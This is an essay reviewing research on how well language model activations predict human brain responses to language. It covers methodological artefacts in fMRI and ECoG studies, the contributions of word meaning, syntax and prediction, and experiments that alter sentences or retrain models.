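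The published version appeared ten months after the review and makes narrower claims. The preprint's title referred to "illusions of alignment" that "emerge from fragile methods", while the published title says only that spurious alignment "can emerge" from them.

Larger datasets are better but still contain artefacts, such as the drift that Antonello and colleagues found at the start of scans. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had an AI agent write encoding features by hand, so that a person could read what each one computes. When they applied these features to fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, they found a confound in the data. A regression on thousands of unlabelled activations can rely on such a confound without anyone noticing.

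### Tests on other data and with stricter controls

*How well do language models describe the brain?* (Fodor, 2025) reanalysed six fMRI datasets with a total of 74 participants, who read sentences or who read or listened to stories. It estimated one brain response per sentence and compared these responses with language models and static embeddings, using both encoding models and RSA. With both methods, every model was positively related to every dataset. Language models usually matched the brain responses better than static embeddings did, but the advantage was modest and varied between datasets. Fodor and Suzuki report in a preprint that the advantage was unrelated to a model's size or complexity.

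The six datasets include the reading data, but most had not been used in this dispute before, so the small advantage over static embeddings is not limited to the data that Schrimpf and colleagues used. The positive relations are harder to interpret, because estimating one response per sentence doesn't remove the resemblance between neighbouring sentences that caused the problem in the reading data. This resemblance can affect RSA too. Two sentences from the same passage have similar activations when they share a topic, and similar brain images partly because they are seconds apart. Using one response per sentence may also hide some of the benefit of context, since word-to-word changes average out.

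*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* tests whether the right architecture is enough by comparing text models with three similar models trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. The protein models reached at most 3% of the noise ceiling, while the text models ranged from 23% to 65%. Training on language clearly matters for these scores, since the architecture and the fill-in task are not enough to produce them.

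The comparison can't show why language training matters. It uses the reading experiment with 243 sentences and splits the data 80/20 five times, but the study doesn't state whether passages were kept whole. If they were not, the text models could have gained an advantage from neighbouring sentences, because they assign similar activations to sentences on the same topic. A protein model doesn't encode topics, so it would not gain this advantage. The study also has no baseline for sentence length or position. It reports that scores fell by up to 0.4 when information about word position was removed from the text models. Word order may be important for the match, but removing this information from a trained model also disrupts the rest of its computation.

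The strictest tests come from Xiao Jia at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, sets four requirements under the name L-PACT:

1. The activations must predict brain responses better than simple features and better than the best of several control versions.
2. The pattern of scores across electrodes or sensors must resemble the pattern found when one brain recording is compared with another.
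3. Removing a particular quantity from the activations, such as surprisal, must specifically harm the prediction of responses linked to that quantity.
4. The match must be large relative to the agreement between brain recordings.

Jia applied these tests to the podcast ECoG data, to recordings from electrodes in the brains of ten patients watching films, and to MEG recordings of 11 people listening to stories. None of the 146 combinations of dataset, model and other settings met any of the requirements.

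A month later, Jia (2026) published a second analysis of the same three datasets, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*. To pass, a combination only had to predict better than the controls, and 67 of 432 did. All 67 came from the two sets of electrode recordings and none from MEG. When Jia averaged the results by participant, however, the best control outperformed the language model in all three datasets.

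The first requirement is very hard to meet because the language model has to beat the best of eight types of control. These include random numbers that change as slowly as the activations do, activations shifted in time, and activations computed from reversed or scrambled text. If all nine sets of features predicted equally well, noise alone would put one of the controls first about eight times in nine. Some controls also keep much of the linguistic information, such as one that uses real activations with the layer labels mixed up. Losing to that control would suggest that the choice of layer doesn't matter, but not that the activations lack information about language. Jia acknowledges that such controls can absorb real effects of language.

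A more basic problem is that there was hardly any prediction to test. In the second analysis, about half of the 11,232 raw scores were positive, as pure noise would produce. The average correlations per participant were 0.006, 0.000 and 0.003, none distinguishable from zero. Other groups have predicted the same podcast recordings well with contiguous splits, so Jia's procedure probably missed a real signal. The models were small, with at most about 1.7 billion parameters, and the analysis summarised the ECoG responses over one second, in which the podcast's speaker says almost three words.

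Jia checked that the tests can succeed. The tests detected a strong artificial signal, and in the film recordings, one session of a patient's brain activity passed as a model of another session. But in the podcast data, one patient's brain activity did not pass as a model of another's. If a second human brain also fails a test, a language model's failure on it is weak evidence against the model. L-PACT is more useful as a list of what a claim about shared organisation or a shared algorithm would have to show.

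### Why the verdicts differ

The studies disagree largely because they compare language models with different baselines. Fodor tests whether the relation between model activations and brain responses is above zero. Hadidi and colleagues measure how much stronger that relation is than the one for position, word rate and static embeddings, and Jia tests whether it is stronger than the best of eight controls. The same model could easily pass the first test, show only a small gain in the second and fail the third.

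Small datasets also favour simple features, because four weights for sentence position are much easier to estimate from a few hundred sentences than 1,600 weights for a layer of GPT2-XL. Simple features can therefore predict brain responses nearly as well as the model does, even if the brain responds to much more than they describe. Both Feghhi and colleagues and Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their results show convincingly that these datasets can't support the original conclusions, but position and single words might explain less of the response in someone who has listened to 20 hours of stories.

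The table applies the reanalyses to the main findings so far.

| Earlier finding | Status | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations predict brain responses to new text | Stands | It holds with contiguous splits in the reading and ECoG data, and on whole held-out stories in larger datasets |
| GPT2-XL explains nearly all the explainable variance in the reading data | Falls | The score depended on shuffled splits |
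| GPT2-XL predicts the story data of Schrimpf and colleagues | Falls | With contiguous splits, it adds nothing to position and word rate |
| GPT-like models match the brain better than BERT-like models | Falls in these datasets | The advantage depended on shuffled splits and last-token pooling |
| The transformer architecture is brain-like even without training | Falls in these datasets | Position and word rate account for over 98% of the untrained model's score |
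| Models that predict words better have higher brain scores | Falls in these datasets, open elsewhere | Larger samples show the link, but it breaks down late in training |
| Contextual embeddings predict better than static ones | Stands, but the size of the gain is open | The gain is modest in the six datasets that Fodor reanalysed |
| Larger models match the brain better | Open | Scores rise with size in long recordings, but Fodor and Suzuki found no relation |
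| A child-sized amount of training text is enough | Open | The original test used shuffled splits; the early rise in the Pythia models gives some support |
| Instruction tuning improves the match | Open | The effect is small and rests partly on shuffled splits |
| A model matches the brain best in its main training language | Stands | Guo and colleagues held out whole scanning runs and used other data |
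| Brain activity before a word reflects a prediction of that word | Open | Neighbouring words carry information about each other, whatever the split |

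## Which information in the model predicts the brain

In the reading dataset, sentence length, position and static word embeddings account for most of what GPT2-XL predicts, but that result doesn't show what produces the match in longer recordings. The main candidates are word meaning, sentence structure, the wider context and next-word prediction. They are hard to separate because they vary together in ordinary text. When a story moves from a kitchen to a car chase, the vocabulary changes, and sentence length and the predictability of the next word may change too.

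### Word meaning

In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) fitted an encoding model that predicts brain responses from GPT2-XL's activations. They fitted it on the original sentences of the reading dataset, such as "it is in every beekeeper's interest to conserve local plants that produce pollen". They then tested whether GPT2-XL's activations for an altered version of a sentence could still predict the brain's response to the original.

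| What GPT2-XL received in the test | Raw correlation |
| --- | --- |
| The original sentence | 0.35 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 |
| All words in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Content words only | 0.28 |
| Nouns and pronouns only | 0.21 |
| Function words only ("in every to that") | 0.06 |
| A paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Another sentence from the same passage | 0.31 |
| A sentence on the same topic | 0.11 |
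| A random sentence | 0.01 |

Reversing the sentence lowered the score by about a quarter, while deleting the content words lowered it by 83%. The researchers concluded that the match depends mainly on the meanings of the words and much less on their arrangement. The pattern was similar when they also fitted the encoding model on altered sentences, so the strangeness of the altered text doesn't explain the result.

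But Kauf and colleagues used shuffled splits, and an encoding model that mostly identifies which passage a sentence came from would produce similar results. A reversed sentence still contains "beekeeper's" and "pollen", which identify the passage, whereas "in every to that" could come from any passage. Replacing a sentence with another from the same passage worked as well as replacing it with a paraphrase, while a sentence that shared only its topic did far worse. Over half of the sentences in the same-passage test kept their own activations, because the test set often held no other sentence from that passage, but the pattern held when the researchers cut this share to 17%. In one version of the analysis, even lists of random words predicted brain responses surprisingly well. Kauf and colleagues attribute this to an unwanted interaction between the preceding text they gave the model and the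 way they split the data.

Their conclusion may still be right for these recordings. When Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages, static word embeddings also improved predictions much more than sentence structure did. But this doesn't show that word order is unimportant in general, because a reader can work out who conserves what from "beekeeper", "conserve" and "plants" in any order, and GPT2-XL may be able to as well. Kauf and colleagues point out that order would matter more in a sentence like "The boy introduced the teacher to the girl".

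In *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, Kolling and Toneva (2026) tested word meaning on stories from *The Moth*, holding out a whole story. They described each content word by 65 human-readable properties, such as how strongly it relates to faces, colour, duration or fear. Four language models scored each word on these properties, using a context of ten tokens. The scores reached 75–81% of the noise ceiling for human ratings when compared with the judgments of 921 people.

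In seven listeners, LLaMA2-7B's activations explained 3.9% of the variance in brain responses, and the 65 properties explained 2.8%. Together they explained 3.9%, hardly more than LLaMA2-7B alone. The properties therefore accounted for 71% of what LLaMA2-7B predicted, and the other 29% was unique to the model. Some of that 29% may come from context, since LLaMA2-7B received at least 256 preceding words.

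Removing the most important property, "Number", reduced the variance the properties shared with LLaMA2-7B by only about 3%. Removing the top 20 together reduced it by 27%, but the reductions from removing each one separately add up to only 17%, because related properties still carry some of the removed property's information. Concrete properties such as "Face" and "Music" shared more variance with the model than abstract ones such as "Benefit".

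The 71% probably overstates the role of meaning. The researchers added up the scores of all the words spoken while each brain image was taken, so their features also rise when the speaker says more content words in that time. In the story recordings that Hadidi and colleagues analysed, position and word rate predicted nearly everything that GPT2-XL predicted. Kolling and Toneva's comparison has no separate baseline for word rate, so it can't show how much of the shared variance reflects only the number of words.

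Researchers can also isolate meaning by looking at what a speaker's brain activity has in common with a listener's. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) used MEG to record a Mandarin speaker telling eight stories, and then 22 people listening to the recording. They predicted the listeners' activity from the speaker's and measured how much ten dimensions of meaning contributed beyond the sound of the speech. Twenty people and five language models, including GPT-4.1, had rated 766 of the words on these dimensions.

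Ratings from people and from models both helped to explain the link between the brains, and larger models came closer to the human result. The biggest differences were in animacy, emotion and socialness. The models' ratings were answers rather than activations, and the raters saw each word without its context. Even so, the study illustrates how two sets of features can predict brain activity about equally well overall while organising meaning differently.

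### Sentence structure

Fresen, Choenni and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models That Accurately Represent Syntactic Structure Exhibit Higher Representational Similarity*, reached a different conclusion from Kauf and colleagues. They used fMRI recordings of 16 people reading 60 Dutch sentences, and examined only a small region of the left temporal lobe that earlier work had linked to syntax. For eight layers in each of five models related to BERT, they measured how well a simple read-out could recover the grammatical links between words from the activations, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. They also measured each layer's similarity to the brain region under RSA.

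Layers that represented the grammatical links more accurately were also more similar to the brain. When the researchers scrambled the models' input so that no three consecutive words made sense together, this relation disappeared and the average RSA score fell by two thirds, from 0.086 to 0.029. When Kauf and colleagues reversed the words, their score fell by a quarter. The choice of region and the use of RSA may each explain part of the difference. Unlike a regression, RSA can't single out the activations that reflect content words.

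The result is still a correlation across layers, and layers that represent grammar well may be good at other things too. The models were also more similar to the brain on more complex sentences, even though they represented the structure of those sentences less accurately. Within each level of complexity, though, more accurate layers remained more brain-like.

In the abstract of a later talk, *Language models for cognitive neuroscience*, the study's co-author Micha Heilbron makes a stronger claim, calling high-level syntactic abstractions "a key driver" of the match. The survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023) describes supporting evidence from Subba Reddy Oota and colleagues, who removed surface, syntactic and semantic properties from BERT's activations one at a time. Each removal lowered the brain score in all layers, and syntactic properties had the largest effect on how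 the score changed from layer to layer.

Kauf and colleagues had compared one summary of a whole sentence with one slow fMRI response, so they suggested that faster recordings might reveal more of a role for structure. Two newer studies fit this suggestion. One of them, *Beyond next-word prediction*, a 2026 preprint, compares GPT2-XL with EEG recordings of people reading word sequences matched for predictability. The match between model and EEG was better when the sequences had syntactic structure, worse when the words combined into a meaningful whole, and unchanged when the words were merely associated with each other.

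The other study, *Tree-like neural codes for syntax in the human brain*, used electrodes inside the brain. A few interpretable components explained most of a neural network's predictions of brain activity. In the first half-second after a word ended, these components reflected the word's form and simple syntactic features. Between 0.8 and 1.2 seconds after the word ended, they reflected the sentence's tree structure, or how its words group into phrases and those phrases into larger ones.

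Word meaning and sentence structure can both help predict brain responses, in proportions that depend on the recording, the brain area and the measure. Word meaning appears to contribute more when fMRI responses are averaged over whole sentences. The evidence that structure contributes is more recent and comes from small samples or short reports, but it would be hard to explain if the models matched the brain only word by word.

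### The wider context

Contextual embeddings usually predict brain responses better than static ones, though the size of the advantage is disputed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, found a case where contextual embeddings did no better. They used the same recordings of *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English and French as Guo and colleagues, also held out whole scanning runs, and divided each brain into 416 regions.

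A multilingual version of BERT predicted activity in many of the same regions in all three languages, including areas deep below the cortex. The correlations were small, averaging at most 0.038 in any of the large brain networks. FastText, a set of static word embeddings, did as well as BERT or slightly better.

Because FastText and BERT differ in training and vocabulary as well as in their use of context, the researchers also compared BERT's last layer with its own static input embeddings. In English, the last layer explained variance that the input embeddings did not in 46 brain regions, and the input embeddings explained nothing extra in any region. Context therefore adds information, but these regions were not concentrated in the areas that neuroscientists associate with context.

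This was a weak test of whether context helps, because BERT received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, and the book has simple grammar and a mostly linear plot. The highest scores were in primary auditory cortex, which suggests that some of the prediction reflects the pace or sound of the speech. Context may help a model more in a story where the listener has to remember who said what ten minutes earlier.

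### Next-word prediction

Models that predict words more accurately often have higher brain scores, and some researchers have taken this as evidence that the brain also works by predicting words. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, propose another explanation. To predict the next word, a model has to learn features such as parts of speech, topics and references. These features are useful for almost any language task, so they also help to predict brain responses to language, whether or not the brain predicts words.

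To test this, they took 97 sets of features from a range of networks, including static embeddings, GPT-2, BERT, networks that label parts of speech, and networks that translate English into Mandarin or German. They measured how well each set predicted the fMRI responses of five people who had each heard about five hours of stories. They then correlated this brain score with three other abilities:

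| Ability of a feature set | Correlation with brain score |
| --- | --- |
| Predicting the next word | 0.85 |
| Predicting the other 96 feature sets | 0.86 |
| Predicting features from the English-to-German network | 0.78 |

For the second row, they compressed each set to 20 numbers per word, so that longer lists would have no advantage, and compared how well each pair of sets predicted a third. If set A predicts the third set better than set B on 75% of the test data, A scores 0.75/0.25 = 3 against B. A's average score over every choice of B and the third set measures how generally useful its information is.

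The correlation of 0.85 with next-word prediction doesn't show that the brain predicts words. By the same reasoning, the correlation of 0.78 with German translation would suggest that English speakers understand a story by translating it into German, yet none of the participants spoke fluent German. A more plausible explanation is that predicting brain responses, predicting the next word and translating into German all depend on good general features. The correlations with next-word prediction and with general usefulness don't differ significantly, so they can't show which of the two matters.

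In GPT-2, next-word prediction improves almost steadily from the first layer to the last, but the brain score peaks 60–80% of the way through the layers and then drops. The last layer could still capture a prediction signal that the middle layers miss, perhaps in only a few voxels. Antonello and Huth tested this by fitting encoding models with the ninth layer of the small GPT-2, with its twelfth and last layer, and with both. The last layer explained no significant variance beyond the ninth anywhere in the cortex, while the ninth explained some variance that the last did not.

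Predictive coding is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors. Its defenders could reply that the brain may predict concepts instead of specific words, that fMRI may be too slow to detect the predictions, or that the language system may learn by predicting even if its activity doesn't represent predictions. Antonello and Huth find the idea of conceptual prediction plausible but too vague to test, and ask its supporters to say what result would count against it. They claim only that encoding models don't currently support predictive coding, and say that none of their results are evidence against it.

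I think the reply about learning is the hardest to answer. GPT-2's middle layers were shaped by next-word training, yet they are not the best at predicting the next word. If a brain had learned by prediction, most of its activity could likewise represent intermediate features. The layer comparison is therefore evidence against the brain representing next words the way GPT-2's last layer does, but it provides little evidence about how the brain learned.

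Yang and colleagues looked for a quantity in the model that varies across layers as the brain score does. They tried surprisal, calculated from each layer, and intrinsic dimensionality, the number of independent ways in which the activations vary. (A curled sheet of paper occupies three dimensions, but two numbers specify any position on it, so its intrinsic dimensionality is two.) Surprisal fell from layer to layer, with a sharp drop at the end, and dimensionality peaked at the tenth of twelve layers. Neither followed the brain score, which was highest in the middle layers.

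This is evidence against both as general explanations, but there was little variation to explain, because most pairs of layers didn't differ significantly in brain score in most brain regions. The activations still changed steadily with depth. Yang and colleagues suggest that the brain-relevant information is largely word meaning, which stays the same from layer to layer while other information changes. They also cite studies of other models in which dimensionality did roughly follow the brain score.

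Surprisal does better as a direct predictor of brain responses. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used high-resolution fMRI recordings of eight people who heard 200 unrelated sentences. In voxels that respond most to hard-to-process sentences, a sentence's average surprisal predicted the response as well as surprisal and a model's activations combined. In voxels that distinguish concrete from abstract sentences, surprisal alone did worse than the combination. In three datasets, surprisal alone predicted responses relatively well in the frontal part of the language network, while responses in the temporal part depended more on content. As with the stronger brain responses to surprising words, the link with surprisal may reflect the effort of understanding rather than prediction.

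### How much of the activations the match involves

A good brain score can give the impression that a whole layer of the model resembles the brain. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, measured how much of the layer the prediction actually needs. Their method, reduced-rank regression, has four steps:

1. Fit a ridge regression from the activations *X* to all voxels or electrodes at once. This gives a table of weights *W* and predictions *XW*.
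2. Find the *k* patterns across voxels that account for most of the variation in these predictions, and call them *V*ₖ.
3. Calculate *WV*ₖ, which gives the *k* directions in the activations that produce those patterns.
4. Reduce each word's activations to their *k* values along these directions, fit a new encoding model on them and test it on held-out data. Repeat with larger *k* until the score stops rising.

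Suppose a layer has two activations, *a* and *b*, and the regression weights for three voxels are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−3, −6). The predictions for all three voxels depend only on *a* + 2*b*, so one direction (*k* = 1) is enough. The other direction, 2*a* − *b*, doesn't affect the predictions, even if it varies ten times as much from word to word.

Paris and Finn used principal component analysis (PCA) for comparison. PCA keeps the directions along which the activations vary most, without using the brain data, so in this case it would choose that useless direction.

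They applied both methods to the podcast ECoG recordings, to electrode recordings of three people watching the film *Cars 2*, and to fMRI recordings of eight people listening to stories. The models included GPT2-XL, Llama 3 8B and an untrained GPT-2. Reduced-rank regression matched the score of the full set of dimensions with only 1–3% of them, which would be 16 to 48 of GPT2-XL's 1,600. It often scored slightly higher than the full set, presumably because it discarded activations that only added noise. PCA usually needed hundreds of dimensions to match the full set.

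A high brain score is therefore no evidence that the brain shares the language model's whole representation. An encoding model can predict brain responses just as well from at most 3% of the language model's dimensions, and the directions it needs are not the ones that dominate the language model's activity. Brain recordings thus show that the brain and the language model can share information without organising it in the same way.

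But the shared part could be larger than 1–3%. Paris and Finn note that brain recordings may be too coarse to reveal more than a few dozen dimensions, in which case better recordings would show more overlap. Alternatively, the activations may lack information that the brain represents. The few directions are not specific to individual brains, since directions found in one group of participants also predicted responses in a person left out of the group and, to a lesser extent, across datasets.

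It is less clear what information these directions contain. They carried more information than an equally sized set of PCA directions about a word's position in its sentence and about GPT-2's uncertainty over the next word. In the fMRI data, but not in the electrode data, they also carried more information about how concrete a word is. In addition, they carried more information about how loud the speech was. The models received only a transcript, so the regression had evidently picked out properties of the text that correlate with loudness. A direction can therefore predict brain responses well because it correlates with something the model never received.

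Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one mixes several kinds of information. Lepori and colleagues therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as questions or descriptions of scenery. *Back to the Feature* applies the same technique to ECoG recordings. In the raw activations, different brain regions seemed to rely on much the same information, but the separated features showed that the superior temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus rely on different features.

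Lepori and colleagues used an autoencoder that orders its 32,000 features from general to specific. The general features have to approximate the activations on their own, and the rest add detail. An average of 18 features per voxel predicted brain responses about as well as the original activations did, and the general features were the best predictors. The researchers see this as a deeper correspondence than a brain score alone would imply, because the brain seems to share the model's main distinctions and not just obscure ones.

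This appears to conflict with the finding that the brain-predictive directions are not the model's dominant ones, along which its activations vary most. Part of the explanation may be that a general feature can be useful for describing many texts without being among those dominant directions. Lepori and colleagues also averaged over whole sentences, which favours broad features, while Paris and Finn worked with words in continuous speech. Some of the general information is also not about meaning. Two of the features that often predicted voxel responses are active only on the first token of a text, so their average over a sentence just reflects the sentence's length.

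## Experiments that change the sentences or the model

Experiments can separate word meaning, sentence structure and predictability, which vary together in ordinary text. Experimenters who write the sentences can keep the words the same and change only who does what to whom. They can also retrain the model to remove information from it and test which abilities get worse. Kauf and colleagues altered the sentences only for GPT2-XL, and their brain recordings came from people who had read the originals.

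### Choosing sentences to raise or lower brain activity

Tuckute, Sathe, Srikant and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, used an encoding model to pick new sentences for people to read. Five people first read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in the scanner, and the researchers averaged each sentence's response over the language network. They fitted a regression from GPT2-XL's activations to these averages and used it to predict responses to about 1.8 million other sentences. They then showed three new participants the 250 sentences with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest.

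The sentences chosen to drive the network, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", produced responses about 86% stronger than baseline sentences did. The sentences chosen to suppress it, such as "We were sitting on the couch", produced responses about 98% weaker than baseline, barely above the resting level. A review, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), names surprisal and well-formedness as the main determinants of the response.

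This is a harder test than predicting held-out data. The fitting used no data from the new participants, so the similarity between neighbouring images in one person's scan can't explain the result. The result shows that researchers can use a language model to control how strongly the language network responds.

This result doesn't prove that GPT2-XL represents the meaning of these sentences as people do. The encoding model predicts a single number per sentence, and two sentences with opposite meanings can have the same number. If the overall response of the brain's language network mostly follows how hard a sentence is to process, the activations only needed to carry information about difficulty. Choosing sentences by surprisal alone might then have worked nearly as well. This is plausible because Lepori and colleagues found that surprisal alone was enough to predict activity in voxels that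 respond more to hard sentences.

### Same words, different roles

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words in a different order, which changes who bit whom. A representation that averages the words' static embeddings is identical for both sentences. In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) compare this kind of representation with VerbNet-CN, which keeps a separate embedding for each role. The verb is "bit" in both sentences, but "dog" is the agent (the one who acts) in the first and the patient (the one acted upon) in the second.

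To compare two sentences, VerbNet-CN gives every role that both of them fill a similarity of 0.5 plus the cosine between the embeddings in that role. A role that only one sentence fills gets 0. The total is a weighted average, with a weight of 3 for the verb, 2 for the agent and the patient, and 0.5 for details such as location. Suppose that the embeddings of "dog", "man", "bit" and "park" have nothing in common, so the cosine between any two of them is 0. For the two biting sentences, the verb gets 1.5 and the other roles get 0.5 each:

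(3 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5) / 7 = 0.93

Two identical sentences would get 1.5. The table adds a third sentence, which keeps the roles but mentions a place:

| Compared with "The dog bit the man" | Average of the words (maximum 1) | Words sorted by role (maximum 1.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The man bit the dog | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The dog bit the man in the park | 0.87 | 1.40 |

Both methods capture that all three sentences are about a dog, a man and a bite. But the reversed sentence is the closer match by the word average and the more distant one by the role-based method.

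Fodor and colleagues wrote 108 sentences, in six sets of 18, to find out which ordering the brain follows. Each set is built around a base sentence such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants add a time or place, which changes the vocabulary more than the meaning. Others replace the subject, the verb or the object. In the swapped variants, the nouns trade roles, as in "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment", which changes the meaning but hardly changes the words. The 108 sentences make 5,778 pairs, and in 918 of these both sentences come from the same set and share much of their vocabulary.

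The researchers recruited 39 native English speakers at the University of Melbourne. They excluded seven for poor answers to comprehension questions and two for moving their heads, which left 30. The participants read each sentence up to four times in a 7-tesla scanner, with voxels of 1.6 millimetres. Each participant saw the sentences in a different random order, so sentences with similar words did not tend to appear next to each other in a scan. This removes the artefact that raised the scores in the older reading dataset.

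The researchers then used RSA to compare four kinds of model with the brain responses, controlling for differences in sentence length. They tested the word average, VerbNet-CN, five transformers, whose correlations they averaged, and AMR-Smatch, which turns each sentence into a graph of linked concepts and counts the links that two graphs share. Over all 5,778 pairs, every model correlated positively with the language network. The transformers did no better than the word average, presumably because vocabulary alone distinguishes most of the sentences. The models' correlations differed on the 918 pairs with similar words. The table also shows how well each model matched the judgments of 502 other people, who rated the similarity of sentence pairs online.

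| Model | Correlation with the language network | Correlation with human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the words | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Five transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Concept graph (AMR-Smatch) | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Words sorted by role (VerbNet-CN) | 0.070 | 0.698 |

A negative correlation means that a model tends to rate pairs as similar when the brain responses differ. This can happen in the dog example because the word average puts swapped sentences close together and sentences with added details further apart, while the brain responses appear to follow the roles more than the word list. The transformers fall in between. Before the analysis, the researchers had registered a prediction that VerbNet-CN would beat the transformers and that the transformers would beat the word average.

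#### What the reviewers objected to

In the reviews that *eLife* published with *When word order matters*, one reviewer pointed out that the ranking of models changes with the choice of sentences. Over all sentence pairs, an early layer of the transformer Llama 3 matched the brain better than any other model. In response, the researchers controlled for the similarity of responses in visual cortex. The transformers' correlations then fell sharply, below those of VerbNet-CN and AMR-Smatch, which suggests that the early layer's match mostly reflected how the sentences looked on the screen.

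The same reviewer noted that the sentences' appearance might also improve the structural models' match to brain responses. On the 918 pairs, AMR-Smatch matched visual cortex better than any other region, although visual cortex presumably doesn't process who brought what to whom. The ranking of the four models did not change under the visual control. VerbNet-CN did about equally well in all regions, so its result is safer than AMR-Smatch's.

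The match with the brain also depends heavily on how similarity is measured. When the researchers compared the same concept graphs by another method, the match was low. Correlations were also low for a second role-based model, which extracted the roles more crudely, and for models of pure syntax, which describe how words group into phrases. Describing sentence structure explicitly is therefore not enough to match the brain, and the result depends on how a model combines structure with word meaning.

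Another reviewer wanted strict minimal pairs, such as "the boy kicked the ball" and "the ball kicked the boy", because many of the 918 pairs still differ in some words. A third asked for a separate analysis of the swapped pairs. Fodor and colleagues declined, arguing that this would leave too few pairs and that the contrast between types of pair distinguishes the models. As a result, the evidence that role swaps cause the transformers' poor match comes from scatter plots rather than a direct test.

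A more serious problem is that the human ratings correlated with the brain responses at close to zero on the 918 pairs, worse than VerbNet-CN. The researchers suspect that the task is the cause, since the raters compared many nearly identical pairs side by side, while the people in the scanner read one sentence at a time. They may be right, but the raters certainly understood the sentences, and their judgments of meaning matched the brain data hardly better than the transformers did. A poor match on this test is therefore weak evidence that a transformer represents meaning differently from people. The transformers' correlations with the ratings themselves were fairly close to VerbNet-CN's.

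#### Roles that a model can use but does not emphasise

The study is evidence that language models can tell who did what to whom, though one headline about it could suggest otherwise. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026), which reported the study for the news site PsyPost, had the phrase "in ways AI language models don't" in its headline. VerbNet-CN uses GPT-4 to label the agent, the patient and the other parts of each sentence. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly how similar the sentences were, its ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.838 on the 918 pairs, higher than any other method.

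Fodor and colleagues say that transformers represent roles and syntax, but claim that a transformer's embedding of a whole sentence gives these less weight than the brain does. RSA can detect this difference in organisation, but a regression might still recover the roles from the same embeddings and use them to predict brain responses.

The claim also applies only to a single list of numbers per sentence. A model that answers "Who was bitten?" can use the separate activations for every word, and a single list may blur these together. When the researchers tested Llama 3 layer by layer, its third and fourth layers had slightly positive correlations on the 918 pairs, close to VerbNet-CN's, and all later layers had negative ones. The sentences are short, similar to each other and free of pronouns and subordinate clauses. The analysis covers a single three-second window and can't show how either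 system works out the roles.

### Training a model to stop predicting the brain

Changing the model can test whether the information it shares with the brain does anything useful. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, retrained models so that their activations would predict brain responses badly, and then tested their knowledge of language. They used BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters. The scans came from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or six people reading eleven stories from *The Moth*. The training works as follows:

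1. The model processes a passage that lasts for five brain images and predicts its words as usual.
2. An extra output, the brain head, predicts the scans from the model's activations.
3. The brain head's weights change so that its predictions improve.
4. The model's own weights change in the opposite direction, so that its activations become less useful to the brain head. They also change to keep word prediction accurate.

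The brain head is trained to maximize the squared correlation between predicted and measured responses. The correlation is squared because −0.5 is as informative about the brain as 0.5. Without squaring, the model could appear to succeed by reversing the sign of every prediction.

This kind of training could damage a model for reasons unrelated to the brain. Merlin and Toneva therefore gave a control model the same training with the scans in random order. The brain head then has no consistent relation to learn, and the control model keeps most of its ability to predict the brain. They compared the two models only for participants where the brain score had dropped significantly but word prediction on held-out text had not. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, this left six of the eight participants.

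The language tests came from Holmes, a benchmark with more than 200 datasets on syntax, word forms, meaning, reasoning and the links between sentences. In each, a simple classifier predicts a property of the text from the model's activations, such as whether "the cucumber were hurled into the air" is grammatical or whether "cucumber" is a singular noun. A model won a dataset if its classifier did significantly better than the other model's.

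The control models won significantly more often overall, though not on all 200 datasets. Their advantage was largest for meaning and syntax, but it wasn't significant in any of the five areas alone when the researchers averaged over all models and texts. The result was clearest for BERT trained on *Harry Potter*, which lost significantly in every area. For GPT-2, the overall loss narrowly missed significance on *Harry Potter* (*p* = 0.055) and was inconsistent on *The Moth*, where the training had removed less of the brain match.

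#### Does the brain match itself matter?

Brain responses to text depend on word meaning and grammar, so training that hides everything predictive of those responses will also hide some information about both. Classifiers that detect them will then do worse. This is a simpler explanation than Merlin and Toneva's conclusion that brain alignment plays a "critical role" in linguistic competence.

Suppose a voxel responds more strongly to questions than to statements. To make this voxel unpredictable, the training has to remove from the activations any sign that a sentence is a question, so a classifier that detects questions will fail. If the extra output had instead predicted the pitch of a speaker's voice, which often rises at the end of a question, the training would have removed the same information and caused the same loss. This loss therefore doesn't show that a language model has to resemble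 the brain.

Earlier results favour this explanation. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that a model's brain score rises during pretraining along with its scores on grammar tests, so removing one could easily reduce the other. The control with shuffled scans shows that the loss depends on the correct pairing of scans and text, but it doesn't rule out this explanation, because shuffled scans carry no information about the text and the control model therefore had no language information to lose.

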